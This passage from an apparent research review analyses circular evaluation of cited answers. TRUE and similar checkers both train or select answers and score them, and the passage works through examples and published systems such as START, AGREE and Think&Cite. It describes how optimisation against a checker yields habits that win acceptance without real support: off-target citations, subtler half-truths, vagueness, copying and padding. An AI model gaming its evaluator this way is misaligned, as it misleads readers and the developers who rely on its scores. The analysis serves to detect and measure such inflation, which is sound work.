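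The term (1 − q₁)·Δf comes from unsupported sentences that now pass. The model still makes claims its sources don't support, but in a form the checker accepts more often. The earlier example of a dropped hedge belongs here if the checker overlooks hedges.

The score can rise even when the citations have not improved. Suppose the share of sentences that their citations support (q) stays at 60%, while the checker's pass rate rises from 85% to 95% for supported sentences (t) and from 20% to 40% for unsupported ones (f). The score then rises from 59% to 73%. Of those 14 points, six come from supported sentences worded in a way the checker is more likely to accept, and eight come from unsupported sentences that now pass.

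### Selecting the best of four

Best-of-four selection shows how a checker that never changes can produce all three parts. Suppose a model writes four versions of a sentence, each with its own citation, and the developer keeps one that the training checker accepts. If several pass, the developer picks one of those at random, and if none passes, the developer picks at random from all four. Each citation has a 60% chance of supporting its sentence, and the checker has the same rates as above, t = 0.85 and f = 0.20. For now, assume that the four versions are independent, both in whether they are supported and in whether the checker errs.

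A single version passes with probability 0.59. The chance that all four fail is 0.41⁴, or 2.8%, so the training checker's score rises from 59.0% to 97.2%.

Real support rises too, because accepted sentences are better than average. Out of 100 versions, the checker accepts 59, of which 51 have support, so an accepted version has an 86.4% chance of being supported. It rejects 41, of which nine have support, or 22.0%. After selection, real support is

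0.972 × 0.864 + 0.028 × 0.220 = 84.6%

Now let a held-out checker score the selected sentences. Assume that it has the same error rates, but that its errors are independent of the training checker's. Its score is

0.846 × 0.85 + 0.154 × 0.20 = 75.0%

All three figures began within a point of each other and have moved far apart. The training checker reports a gain of 38.2 points, the real gain is 24.6 points, and the held-out checker reports 16.0 points. The 38.2 points divide as follows:

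| Part of the measured gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Real improvement, at the checker's old error rates | 16.0 |
| Supported sentences that now pass more often | 12.1 |
| Unsupported sentences that now pass more often | 10.1 |

After selection, the training checker accepts 99% of the supported sentences and 86% of the unsupported ones, up from 85% and 20%. These rates rose because selection removed most of the versions the checker would have rejected, not because the checker became more lenient.

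Real support rose by 24.6 points, but this contributes only 16.0 points to the measured gain because the checker, at its old error rates, registers just 65% of a real change. The split between real improvement and changes in the checker's error rates also depends on the baseline. If the formula used the new error rates to calculate the effect of the change in support, and the old level of support to calculate the effect of the changes in error rates, real improvement would contribute only 3.4 points. The old rates are more useful here because they give the change that an unaffected checker would have reported. With either baseline, the total measured gain is 38.2 points and the real gain is 24.6.

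Drawing more versions makes the problem worse:

| Versions per sentence | Training checker's score | Real support | Held-out checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 84.6% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 86.4% | 76.2% |

The training checker's score approaches 100%, but the share of sentences with real support cannot exceed 86.4%, because only 86.4% of the versions the checker accepts are supported. By then, the checker cannot distinguish the remaining unsupported sentences from the supported ones.

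The assumption that versions are supported independently of one another favors the method. All versions of an answer usually draw on the same retrieved passages, and if those passages lack the needed fact, every version may be unsupported. In the extreme case, the four versions of a sentence are either all supported or all unsupported, while the checker still errs independently on each. Selection then can't improve real support, which stays at 60%. But at least one version passes 99.9% of the time when the versions are supported, and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time when they aren't. The training checker's score rises to 83.6%, and the whole gain of 24.6 points is false. (It equals the real gain in the first case only by coincidence.) An independent held-out checker would still give a score of 59.0%. The real share of the gain can therefore be nearly two-thirds or zero with the same error rates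 and selection rule.

The checker may also make the same error on every version. If it overlooks the same missing hedge in all four, the error can't favor one version over another, and the score does not change. This partly protects best-of-four selection, but training over many rounds can still lead the system to omit hedges from more sentences.

The human evaluation by Gao and colleagues contains a real case of best-of-four selection. Annotators judged the ChatGPT answers that TRUE's recall score had picked:

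| Question set | Recall gain, TRUE | Recall gain, annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 8.6 points | 4.6 points |
| ELI5 | 10.2 points | 8.9 points |

Selection helped on both question sets, but TRUE overstated the benefit on both. About half of the measured gain was real on ASQA and nearly nine-tenths on ELI5. All the gains are smaller than in the worked example, as expected when the developer chooses between whole answers based on the same passages. The sample is small, and TRUE measured a gain of 18.2 points on all 1,000 ELI5 questions, so the ELI5 ratio in particular could be quite different in a larger sample. For the two systems without selection, TRUE's recall scores stayed within two points of the annotators' on both sets. A checker can evidently be accurate on average for ordinary systems and still overstate the performance of a system whose answers it helped to select.

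### When the held-out checker shares errors

In the worked example, the held-out checker made its errors independently. Suppose instead that it gives the same verdict as the training checker on a fraction ρ of sentences, whether right or wrong, and judges the rest independently. Its overall error rates stay the same, and on unselected sentences it still reports 59.0%. After best-of-four selection its score is

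s = ρ × 97.2% + (1 − ρ) × 75.0%

| Fraction of copied verdicts (ρ) | Score after selection | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 16.0 points |
| 0.25 | 80.5% | 21.5 points |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 27.1 points |
| 1 | 97.2% | 38.2 points |

The real gain is 24.6 points throughout. A held-out checker with few shared errors understates it, and one with many overstates it. At ρ = 0.39 the two distortions cancel, so the measured gain happens to be correct. Testing the checker on ordinary sentences would not show which case applies, because its error rates and its score before selection are the same in every row.

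The benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about ρ. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges and found that pairs agreed on 76.9% to 93.6% of decisions. The highest agreement was between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies. But two good judges often agree because both are right. Goo and colleagues found little overlap between flagged citations, which is also inconclusive, because a strict checker flags many citations that a lenient one passes even if both rank them similarly. To measure shared errors, researchers need both checkers' verdicts and a blind human label for the same sentences, preferably ones that the trained system wrote.

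Even if a held-out checker's errors are independent, it multiplies every real gain by t − f. At the rates in the table of checkers above, TRUE would measure a real gain of 10 points as about seven. AttrScore-3B would measure it as 4.4, GPT-4o as 3.8 and DeBERTa-NLI as 2.2, if their SciFact rates carried over. A gain that shrinks from 10 points to three under a new checker may therefore be entirely real. A developer who knows t and f can correct for this if both rates are the same for the old and new systems.

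The held-out checker's error rates may change as the model improves. A better model may combine facts from several passages in one sentence, which is harder for some checkers to verify. Suppose real support rises from 60% to 70%, but the checker's true acceptance rate falls from 85% to 75% because the new sentences are more complex. If its false acceptance rate f stays at 20%, the score falls from 59.0% to 58.5%, because the improvement adds 6.5 points and the extra rejections subtract 7.0. A flat held-out score is therefore weak evidence that support did not improve, and a rising circular score is also weak evidence of improvement.

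### Habits that win acceptance without support

Training favours whatever passes the checker, including habits that help unsupported sentences pass. Human annotators would catch these sentences by comparing them with their sources.

One way to gain from a checker's errors is to cite a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a statement lists wrist splinting, anti-inflammatory medication and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. The cited passage says that early treatment can often relieve the symptoms without surgery and that doctors recommend nonsurgical treatment first for mild cases. It mentions neither splints nor medication. The annotators marked the citation as no support, but TRUE gave it a score of 0.52. That score is the probability of the answer "1" (supported), so TRUE would probably accept the citation in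 ALCE's yes-or-no scoring. A model rewarded for such citations learns to find passages on the same topic, which is easier than finding passages that support the claim.

Another way is to make errors subtler. Leung and colleagues found that their judges rejected nearly all claims that had been edited to say the opposite, but only about 86% of those with a wrong attribution, an understated number or a mixture of true and false elements. The false acceptance rate, f, is therefore an average over kinds of error. If training removes a model's outright contradictions but leaves its half-truths, f rises even if the model writes no new half-truths, and real support rises too. If the model instead replaces contradictions with half-truths, the score still rises but real support stays the same.

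These figures may overstate how many errors judges catch. About 60% of the claims in the benchmark were edited, but 82% of the pairs failed the support check. Many pairs must therefore have failed because the source didn't support an unedited claim, and the detection figures cover only edited claims. These failures are also more like the mistakes a citation system makes on its own.

Extra citations can also raise the score, because a second or third passage gives the checker more text in which to find an apparent match. ALCE's precision score should discourage this, but TRUE failed to flag about a quarter of the irrelevant citations in the sample that Gao and colleagues annotated.

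Checkers that read whole reports can also respond to appearance. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 52 comparisons of research reports in which at least two of three language-model judges were wrong. In four of them (7.7%), the judges overlooked or tolerated missing or invented references, often where the report contained precise numbers. In another four, they mistook length and formatting for quality. Most of the errors occurred because the judges assessed the reports on qualities that were not in the scoring guide. Because the sample is small and consists only of failures, it does not show how common these mistakes are.

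### Habits that win real support in a poorer answer

A model can also raise its score by writing sentences that its sources do support, and still serve the reader worse. This counts as real improvement in the formula because q rises. Neither a different checker nor annotators who judge only support would detect the problem.

Copying is the clearest example. Besides the answer made of two copied sentences, Gao and colleagues tested one that repeats the entire top search result and cites it. On ASQA:

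| Answer | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences of top passage | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Each shortcut does badly on only one of the other scores. The whole passage contains almost as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT's response but is too long to resemble a human answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that ALCE resists shortcuts, but that holds only if researchers report and weigh all the scores. The two tests also don't rule out an intermediate shortcut, such as an answer that combines single sentences from several passages.

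A system can also raise its score by leaving things out, as the trimmed Eiffel Tower answer showed. Shorter answers have an advantage anyway. Across the models that Xu and colleagues tested, answers with more statements tended to have a larger share of statements without a citation (correlation 0.679).

A model can reduce its risk of error without writing fewer sentences by making each claim vaguer. "Researchers tested the drug in a small trial" is easier to support than a sentence about what the trial found, but it tells the reader less. Strict checkers may encourage this vagueness. Leung and colleagues warn that a checker that rejects many good citations could train a model to hedge too much or cite too little.

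Sentence boundaries also affect recall. If a sentence makes two claims and its citation supports only one, a checker that requires full support should reject it, giving a recall of zero. If the claims are split into two sentences with the same citation, recall rises to 50%. The split may help readers see which claim has a source, but the information and evidence are unchanged, so the higher recall doesn't show that the model has become better at finding support.

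Under some scoring rules, longer answers gain instead. One scorer that Xu and colleagues examined, called LQAC, gives full marks to every statement that doesn't need a citation, so adding introductions and transitions raises the average of an answer with bad citations. The two LongCite models, which were fine-tuned to answer questions with citations, outperformed proprietary models when their developers used this scorer. Xu and colleagues built a checker that leaves statements that don't need a citation out of the average. Under it, the LongCite models scored 0.564 and 0.559, and GPT-4o scored 0.898. The LongCite answers were more than four times as long as GPT-4o's and left over 40% of their statements without a citation, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues suggest that LQAC had overrated long answers. When they counted only statements that carried a citation, LongCite scored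 about 0.84 and GPT-4o about 0.95, so most of the original difference came from which statements were counted.

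## Published citation gains scored by the checker that trained them

Four citation systems from 2023 and 2024 used TRUE to choose or reward their answers, then reported scores on ALCE's citation measures, which also rely on TRUE. A fifth, FRONT, is a useful comparison because it used a different checker in training and TRUE only for scoring.

### Which checker trained and which scored

AGREE, the earliest of the five, gives TRUE the largest role, because TRUE picks the citations as well as the answers. In *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to 4,500 training queries from a language model. For each sentence, they found which of five retrieved passages TRUE scored highest. They cited that passage if its score passed a threshold, and otherwise listed the sentence as unsupported. For each query,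 they then chose the answer with the largest share of supported sentences and fine-tuned the model on these answers. The tuned model writes citations and lists unsupported sentences itself. An optional step searches for more passages on those sentences and has the model answer again. TRUE also produces the published scores, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that both the training data and the evaluation depend on it.

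Huang and colleagues, whose reward scheme appeared earlier, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on answers written by ChatGPT. They then improved it in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model generated 16 candidates for each next sentence, and they used rewards based on TRUE's verdicts to choose which eight partial answers to continue. The best finished answer became a training example. In reinforcement learning, they replaced TRUE with a smaller model, AttrScore, to save time. The paper refers only to ALCE's metrics for the final scores and does not name the entailment model behind them. ALCE's standard checker is TRUE, so TRUE almost certainly scored both versions.

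START is the clearest case of one checker doing both jobs. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, name TRUE for the reward and again for the scoring. (This is a different group from the one behind the fine-grained rewards.) A Llama-2-13B model first writes answers from memory, then writes documents containing the claims in those answers, which gives it practice material with known citations. After this warm-up it samples new answers to the same questions, and each answer y receives the reward

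reward(y) = [1 if TRUE accepts every sentence, otherwise 0] × comprehensiveness / robustness

Comprehensiveness is the share of the original answer's claims that the new answer covers. Robustness compares how probable the new answer is with and without irrelevant documents in the prompt. If TRUE rejects even one sentence, the whole reward is zero. START trains on the best answer and uses weaker answers as the rejected ones in preference pairs. It runs this cycle three times. START also calls its citation reward "AttrScore", but computes it with TRUE, not the AttrScore model.

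*Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) involves no training. It uses TRUE to guide a search through possible answers while GPT-4o or a smaller Llama model is writing. Like the fine-grained rewards paper, it identifies the scorer only as ALCE's metrics.

FRONT comes from the START group, who describe it in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They had ChatGPT write cited answers, then filtered these with a classifier they had trained on 8,834 human judgments of full, partial or no support from Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 audit of search engines. The model first learns to copy out supporting quotes before it answers. It then trains on preference pairs that each set a filtered ChatGPT answer against a poor answer from a small model, so no checker has to compare the two. The group scored the model's citations with TRUE.

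The table gives each system's gain in citation recall, in points, over a version of the same system.

| System | Training checker | Scoring checker | Starting point | ASQA gain | ELI5 gain | Independent check of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE (2023) | TRUE | TRUE | Llama-2-13B, prompted | 12.0 | not tested | None in the main results |
| Fine-grained rewards (2024), rejection sampling | TRUE | ALCE metrics, so presumably TRUE | LLaMA-2-7B tuned on ChatGPT answers | 1.9 | 9.1 | None for this version |
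| Fine-grained rewards, reinforcement learning | AttrScore | As above | As above | 1.5 | 1.6 | None for this version |
| Fine-grained rewards, both stages | TRUE, then AttrScore | As above | As above | 3.0 | 11.2 | Manual error review, 30 answers |
| START (2024) | TRUE | TRUE | Llama-2-13B after warm-up | 53.0 | 52.5 | Human annotation, 30 answers |
| Think&Cite (2024) | TRUE, at answer time | ALCE metrics, so presumably TRUE | Same GPT-4o search without TRUE's reward | 8.2 | not reported | None in the main results |
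| FRONT (2024) | Its own classifier | TRUE | LLaMA-2-7B tuned on the same filtered data | 10.0 | 16.3 | TRUE itself is held out |

The systems can't be ranked by their gains because their starting points differ too much. START's gains are so large partly because the warm-up left its model with a recall of only 23.2 on ASQA. The same base model reached 38.4 with two worked examples in its prompt. START's gains over this prompted model were 37.8 points on ASQA and 45.1 on ELI5.

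The headline figures in the abstracts use yet another baseline. START's "25.13% on average" is its mean relative lead in citation F1 (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) over the best previously published system in its comparison on each question set. The leads were 8.0% on ASQA, 20.4% on ELI5 and 47.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. On StrategyQA, a baseline trained on answers from the larger model Mixtral beat all the previously published systems, and START's lead over that baseline is 35%. On ASQA and ELI5, the best competitor was the fine-grained rewards system, which had also trained on TRUE's verdicts. The leads on those two sets therefore compare scores that may both be too high, and they are weak evidence of how much either system improved.

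The table leaves out Trust-Align, a system trained with preference pairs in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), because the checkers used to train and score it are unconfirmed. All the systems listed are from 2023 and 2024, but developers still use one checker for both jobs. In 2026, for example, Crucible filtered its sentences with the same citation check that scored it.

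### Two training methods with two checkers

The fine-grained rewards paper comes closest to a natural experiment on circularity because the same starting model was trained separately with TRUE and with AttrScore.

| Version | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 74.80 | 67.99 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
| Rejection sampling (TRUE) | 76.71 | 74.35 | 58.75 | 55.03 |
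| Reinforcement learning (AttrScore) | 76.30 | 72.38 | 51.29 | 51.09 |
| Both in sequence | 77.83 | 76.33 | 60.86 | 60.23 |

On ELI5, training with TRUE raised recall by 9.1 points, and training with AttrScore raised it by 1.6. Circular evaluation would produce this pattern, since TRUE presumably also scored the results. On ASQA, the recall gains were almost equal. But when Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set, the gap appeared on both sets. Rejection sampling then gained 8.4 points on ASQA and 11.9 on ELI5, compared with 2.6 and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

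The comparison can't isolate the effect of the checker, because the training method changed too. Rejection sampling sampled 16 continuations for each sentence and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning sampled four whole answers per question and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

In the same paper, gains varied with the training method even when the checker stayed the same. In a simpler form of rejection sampling, the model wrote 16 complete answers and one was chosen using the same TRUE-based rewards. ELI5 recall then rose by 4.4 points, about half the gain from choosing sentence by sentence. ASQA recall rose by less than 0.1 points, a smaller gain than reinforcement learning achieved with AttrScore. START's results vary even more. When its developers kept TRUE's verdicts for rejection sampling but dropped the preference pairs, ELI5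 recall after three rounds was 25.3 instead of 62.4.

The reinforcement learning run was also short. To save computing time, Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B for 48,000 episodes, compared with 80,000 for T5-large, a much smaller model trained the same way. T5-large gained 3.7 points of recall on ELI5. The two models differ in other ways, but LLaMA-2-7B might well have gained more from a longer run.

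Training with AttrScore may also improve citations less than training with TRUE. The version used here appears to be the AttrScore-3B that Goo and colleagues tested, which accepted 46% of unsupported claims, compared with 18% for TRUE in ALCE's human evaluation. In the earlier best-of-four calculation, if 60% of sentences start out supported, selection by a checker with TRUE's error rates raises real support to 86%, a gain of 26 points. A checker with AttrScore's rates raises it to only 74%, a gain of 14 points. Neither figure includes any increase in the score from circularity. The error rates come from different texts, so the exact ratio between the gains means little, but a real difference in how well the two checkers train a system could account for much of the gap on ELI5.

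The precision scores also suggest that circularity does not explain all of the gain. Reinforcement learning with AttrScore raised precision by 5.4 points on ELI5 and 4.4 on ASQA, compared with 9.3 and 6.4 for rejection sampling with TRUE. So training with no rewards from TRUE still produced more than half of the precision gain. Some of that could still come from errors the two checkers share, since both are versions of T5.

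The paper does not include rejection sampling with AttrScore or reinforcement learning with TRUE, the two runs that would have separated the effects. Without them, the contrast on ELI5 is a reason to suspect inflation but gives no estimate of its size.

### What happened to the answers' content

Citation recall on ELI5 went up, but the answers covered slightly fewer of the points in the reference answers. ALCE measures this coverage with claim recall. A language model breaks a reference answer into three short claims, and an entailment model checks how many of them the system's answer contains. For Huang and colleagues, claim recall fell from 12.03 to 11.54 after both stages, even though training rewarded covering those claims.

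With 1,000 test questions and three claims each, that is a loss of about 15 claims out of 3,000, which could easily be chance. START shows a larger and steadier fall:

| Stage of START | Sampled training answers that passed | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | – | 23.2 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Round 1 | 42.5% | 68.8 | 47.4 | 11.3 |
| Round 2 | 90.2% | 76.1 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
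| Round 3 | 95.9% | 76.2 | 62.4 | 9.6 |

The version without preference pairs kept its claim recall at 11.9 after three rounds, but its citation recall was far lower. Training on preference pairs therefore accounted for most of the citation gain on ELI5 and most of the loss in claim recall.

This fall in claim recall may come from the retrieved passages rather than from the model sacrificing substance to score well with its checker. FRONT's claim recall also fell, from 9.63 to 9.18, and TRUE had no part in its training. Huang and colleagues found that the five passages retrieved for each ELI5 question contained only 9.13% of the reference claims. A model that reaches 12% must be getting some of those claims from memory, without support from the passages. If it learns to write only what its passages support, its claim recall should fall towards 9%, which is roughly where START and FRONT end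 up. (They used different ELI5 questions, so the match is approximate.) The loss is real for a reader who wanted a full answer, but better citation behaviour would also lower claim recall when the search results are poor.

Vaguer writing would also lower claim recall, and these figures don't show which explanation is right. The ASQA results are somewhat reassuring, because ASQA's passages contain far more of the answers and its correctness score needs no checker, only exact matches with short reference answers. That score rose from 35.6 to 40.1 for the fine-grained rewards model and from 39.2 to 44.2 for START, so on ASQA, at least, neither system raised its citation score by leaving out answers.

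By START's third round, 96% of the sampled training answers passed TRUE's check, so few rejections were left to train on, and any errors TRUE accepted would have gone uncorrected. Meanwhile, on the test questions, ASQA recall stopped rising and ELI5 recall fell by three points. If the model had learned a way of writing that TRUE accepts whatever the sources say, recall on the test questions should also have approached 96%. The plateau rules out a trick that general, but the model could still have learned narrower habits that TRUE wrongly accepts. The training documents were also easier to cite than real search results, because the model had written them to contain the claims.

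### The test on ExpertQA

Huang and colleagues also tested their model on ExpertQA, 2,169 questions that require specialist knowledge and that the model had not seen in training. AutoAIS, the share of sentences that their citations support, rose from 51.33 to 66.12 after both stages. FActScore, the share of claims that are factually correct, barely changed, from 83.46 to 83.78.

The paper doesn't name the model behind AutoAIS, so it's unclear whether the AutoAIS result is independent. It describes AutoAIS only as similar to citation recall. Zhang and colleagues use "AutoAIS" as their name for TRUE, so TRUE is the most likely model here too. If so, ExpertQA tests whether the training carries over to new subjects, but the results are still scored by the same checker used in rejection sampling.

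An appendix to the paper also reports ExpertQA results on ALCE's own measures. Citation recall rose from 49.03 to 58.94, a gain of 9.9 points, compared with 14.8 for AutoAIS. Adding reinforcement learning after rejection sampling raised AutoAIS by 2.6 points but lowered citation recall by 0.5. The paper does not explain the difference. One measure may pool all the sentences while the other averages answer by answer, so changes in answer length would affect them differently.

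Answer length did change. Multiplying each AutoAIS score by the number of sentences gives a rough count of what the checker accepted and rejected:

| Version | Sentences | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 7,293 | 3,740 | 3,550 |
| After rejection sampling | 7,450 | 4,730 | 2,720 |
| After both stages | 6,256 | 4,140 | 2,120 |

Rejection sampling produced about 1,000 more accepted sentences and 800 fewer rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then shortened the answers, and accepted and rejected sentences each fell by about 600. The percentage accepted rose because there were fewer rejected sentences to begin with.

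FActScore measures whether claims are true, not whether their citations support them, so a flat FActScore is consistent with a real AutoAIS gain or one that is entirely an artefact. Before training, five in six claims were already factually correct, but only half the sentences had support from their citations. Many sentences must therefore have been true without a good citation, and a model can fix those citations without making any claim more accurate. The flat score does suggest that the training didn't raise the citation score at the expense of accuracy, but it also shows no measurable gain for people who care mainly about whether an answer is true.

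### Steering the search with the scoring metric

Think&Cite shows how much the scoring checker can add without any training. The system writes one sentence at a time. For each, it composes a search query, retrieves three passages, revises the query if the passages look unhelpful, and writes a cited sentence. It tries three versions of each next sentence, so the possible answers form a tree, and it chooses which branch s to extend by the largest value of

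V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

V(s) is the average reward found so far along that branch, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the same count for its parent p, and w is a weight set to 0.2. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. The reward has two parts, a writing-quality score from a separate language model and the citation F1 of the answer so far, which comes from TRUE.

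A wrongly accepted sentence therefore does more than survive a filter. It raises the value of the branch that leads to it and draws the search in that direction. Li and Ng removed parts of the system one at a time and tested the results on ASQA with GPT-4o:

| Version | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 42.1 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| Search without TRUE's reward | 46.7 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
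| Search without the writing reward | 47.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Full system | 50.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 |

Of the 11.3 points of recall that the full search adds, 8.2 disappear when TRUE's reward is removed. These 8.2 points are the most exposed to circularity, since the search optimizes almost exactly the number the paper reports. Some of them are probably real, because TRUE's reward also raised correctness by 3.4 points, and ASQA scores correctness by matching short answers, without a checker. Favouring well-supported sentences seems to have led the search to passages that contained more of the answers.

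A simpler use of TRUE brought no comparable gain in correctness. As a baseline, Li and Ng had GPT-4o write four answers and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, this raised citation recall from 68.5 to 83.4 but correctness only from 41.3 to 42.1. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 53.1 to 68.2, while claim recall fell slightly. This baseline is the fairest comparison for Think&Cite because both use TRUE for selection. On ASQA, Think&Cite's citation recall is 21 points higher than ordinary GPT-4o's but only six points higher than the best-of-four baseline's.

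When annotators checked ChatGPT answers that Gao and colleagues had selected this way, about half of the measured gain on ASQA was real. That fraction may not apply to Think&Cite. Its search can try three candidate sentences in each of 30 rounds, so it has many more chances to select something TRUE has misjudged than a choice among four whole answers does. But it also retrieves new passages as it goes, so it has more well-supported sentences to choose from.

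### High scores without TRUE in training

Comparing FRONT with the fine-grained rewards model gives the best argument that the measured gains are largely real. Both use LLaMA-2-7B and learned from ChatGPT's answers, but only one was trained on TRUE's outputs.

| System | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained rewards, both stages | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
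| FRONT | 77.7 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 55.3 |

FRONT and the fine-grained rewards model have nearly the same recall, so a small model can reach these scores without training on TRUE's verdicts. FRONT also gained more on ELI5 than the fine-grained rewards model, and 11 of its 16 points came from the preference pairs. This doesn't prove that the fine-grained rewards model reached its recall in the same way, and the two papers used partly different test questions. FRONT's classifier could also share errors with TRUE, although it was trained on people's judgments of search engines and not on TRUE's training data.

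The fine-grained rewards model leads FRONT on precision by five to six points. That lead might come from inflated scores, since TRUE makes more mistakes on single citations than on whole sentences. But Huang and colleagues rewarded precision directly and FRONT's developers did not, so a lead would be expected anyway.

A weak baseline in the START paper shows that TRUE rarely accepts text written without the sources. Llama-2-13B answered ELI5 questions from memory, and TRUE then searched the retrieved documents for the one that best supported each sentence. Although TRUE both chose and scored the citations, citation recall was only 5.7%. So even if none of the sentences had real support, TRUE wrongly accepted at most about 6% of them, with several documents to choose from. For ChatGPT answers written from retrieved passages, the false acceptance rate was about 18%. TRUE seems more likely to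 accept unsupported sentences when they are close to their source in topic and wording, and training makes a model's sentences closer in both. The false acceptance rate on a trained system's answers could therefore be higher than either figure, and TRUE's own scores can't show whether it is.

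## What human annotation of trained systems shows

People can check how often TRUE wrongly accepts a trained system's sentences by comparing them with their sources, but few studies measure the real improvement in citations this way. The most direct measurement, by Gao and colleagues, covers a system that used TRUE to choose among its answers but did not train on TRUE's verdicts. Several teams that did train on a checker's verdicts had people inspect only the finished model, or only the model before reinforcement learning, so they couldn't measure how much training improved it.

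### Why one round of annotation is not enough

Let b be a checker's bias on a given system, meaning its score minus the share of sentences that annotators find supported: b = s − q. The change in bias from before training to after it is

b₁ − b₀ = Δs − Δq

which is the measured gain minus the real gain. Annotating only the trained system gives b₁. This tells readers whether the published score is too high, but not how much of the improvement is real. Suppose a checker scores a system at 50% before training, when annotators find 55% of its sentences supported, and both put it at 70% afterwards. The final score is exactly right, but the checker reports a gain of 20 points and the real gain is 15.

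Annotators also have to read sentences that the checker accepted, because all its wrong acceptances are among them. They should not see its verdicts while they work, because people who trust a language model's labels stop questioning them. Dietz and colleagues include this "rubber-stamp effect" in their catalogue of evaluation faults.

### Choosing the best of four answers

The study by Gao and colleagues comes close to meeting all these conditions. Their annotators, hired through Surge AI, saw a question, one sentence of an answer and all the passages it cited, and judged whether the passages fully supported the sentence. For precision, they saw one citation at a time and chose between full, partial and no support. The protocol does not list TRUE's verdict among the materials they saw. The annotators judged both ordinary ChatGPT answers and answers picked from four candidates using TRUE's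 recall score. Gao and colleagues ran the human evaluation partly because they suspected that TRUE's scores for the picked answers would be biased.

The annotators also judged answers from Vicuna-13B, which serve as a control. TRUE did not contribute to the difference between ChatGPT and Vicuna, so circularity can't explain any overstatement of that difference. The table gives each difference in points.

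| Comparison | Score | According to TRUE | According to annotators | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four over ordinary ChatGPT | ASQA recall | 8.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| | ASQA precision | 6.4 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| | ELI5 recall | 10.2 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| | ELI5 precision | 10.2 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT over Vicuna-13B | ASQA recall | 25.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| | ASQA precision | 24.3 | 25.1 | −0.8 |
| | ELI5 recall | 39.2 | 37.4 | 1.8 |
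| | ELI5 precision | 32.3 | 33.2 | −0.9 |

TRUE overstated the benefit of selection on all four scores. On ELI5 recall it did so by 1.3 points, but it also overstated ChatGPT's lead over Vicuna in recall by almost two points, so an error of that size can occur without any circularity. On ASQA recall, however, nearly half of the gain TRUE measured from selection is missing from the annotators' scores, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's lead over Vicuna.

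On ELI5, TRUE overstated the gain in precision from selection by two points. It scored the ordinary answers two points lower than the annotators did, but both gave the selected answers a precision of 60.6%. Annotating only the selected answers would therefore have missed this error.

Even the ASQA recall result, an excess of four points, could be partly chance. TRUE's labels differ from annotators' on about 15% of sentences, so if each system's sample had 300 sentences (three for each of 100 answers), the excess would have a standard error of about three points. An excess in this direction is expected, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to twice what was observed.

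Annotators also rated how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.7 to 3.9 on ASQA and from 3.5 to 3.6 on ELI5, with no significant differences between systems. On ELI5, Vicuna and ordinary ChatGPT received similar ratings, even though citations supported only 13.4% of Vicuna's sentences and 50.8% of ChatGPT's. People who rate an answer without checking its sources evidently don't notice bad citations, so helpfulness ratings or general preference tests can't replace annotation of the citations.

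These results don't carry over directly to training. Training could inflate the score less than selection does, because TRUE's mistaken approvals of particular training answers don't count towards the score on new questions. It could also inflate the score more, by making a habit that TRUE wrongly accepts far more common than in the original model's answers.

### Matching rankings after training

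One study that trained a model and then compared human with automatic scores found that they agreed. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models to explain, before answering, which documents are relevant and which sentences to cite. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 training examples. The team ran those with long answers through ALCE's scoring tools, which use TRUE, and discarded any with citation recall or precision below 0.8. They also removed examples with wrong answers, which left about 2,000. The same tools then scored the trained model, so the evaluation is circular, although filtering GPT-4's text gives the model less opportunity to exploit TRUE than rewarding its own answers would.

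Xia and colleagues sampled 100 ASQA questions and had two people annotate each example, using a scheme modelled on ALCE's. The annotators' scores ranked the systems in the same order as TRUE's and were often slightly higher. This is good evidence that TRUE did not greatly overestimate how well the trained model's sources supported its answers.

Human annotation of trained systems is weaker evidence about the gain from training. The ALCE results show that TRUE tends to score citation precision too low even without such training, because it misses partial support. Human scores can therefore stay above TRUE's even if training has narrowed the gap between them.

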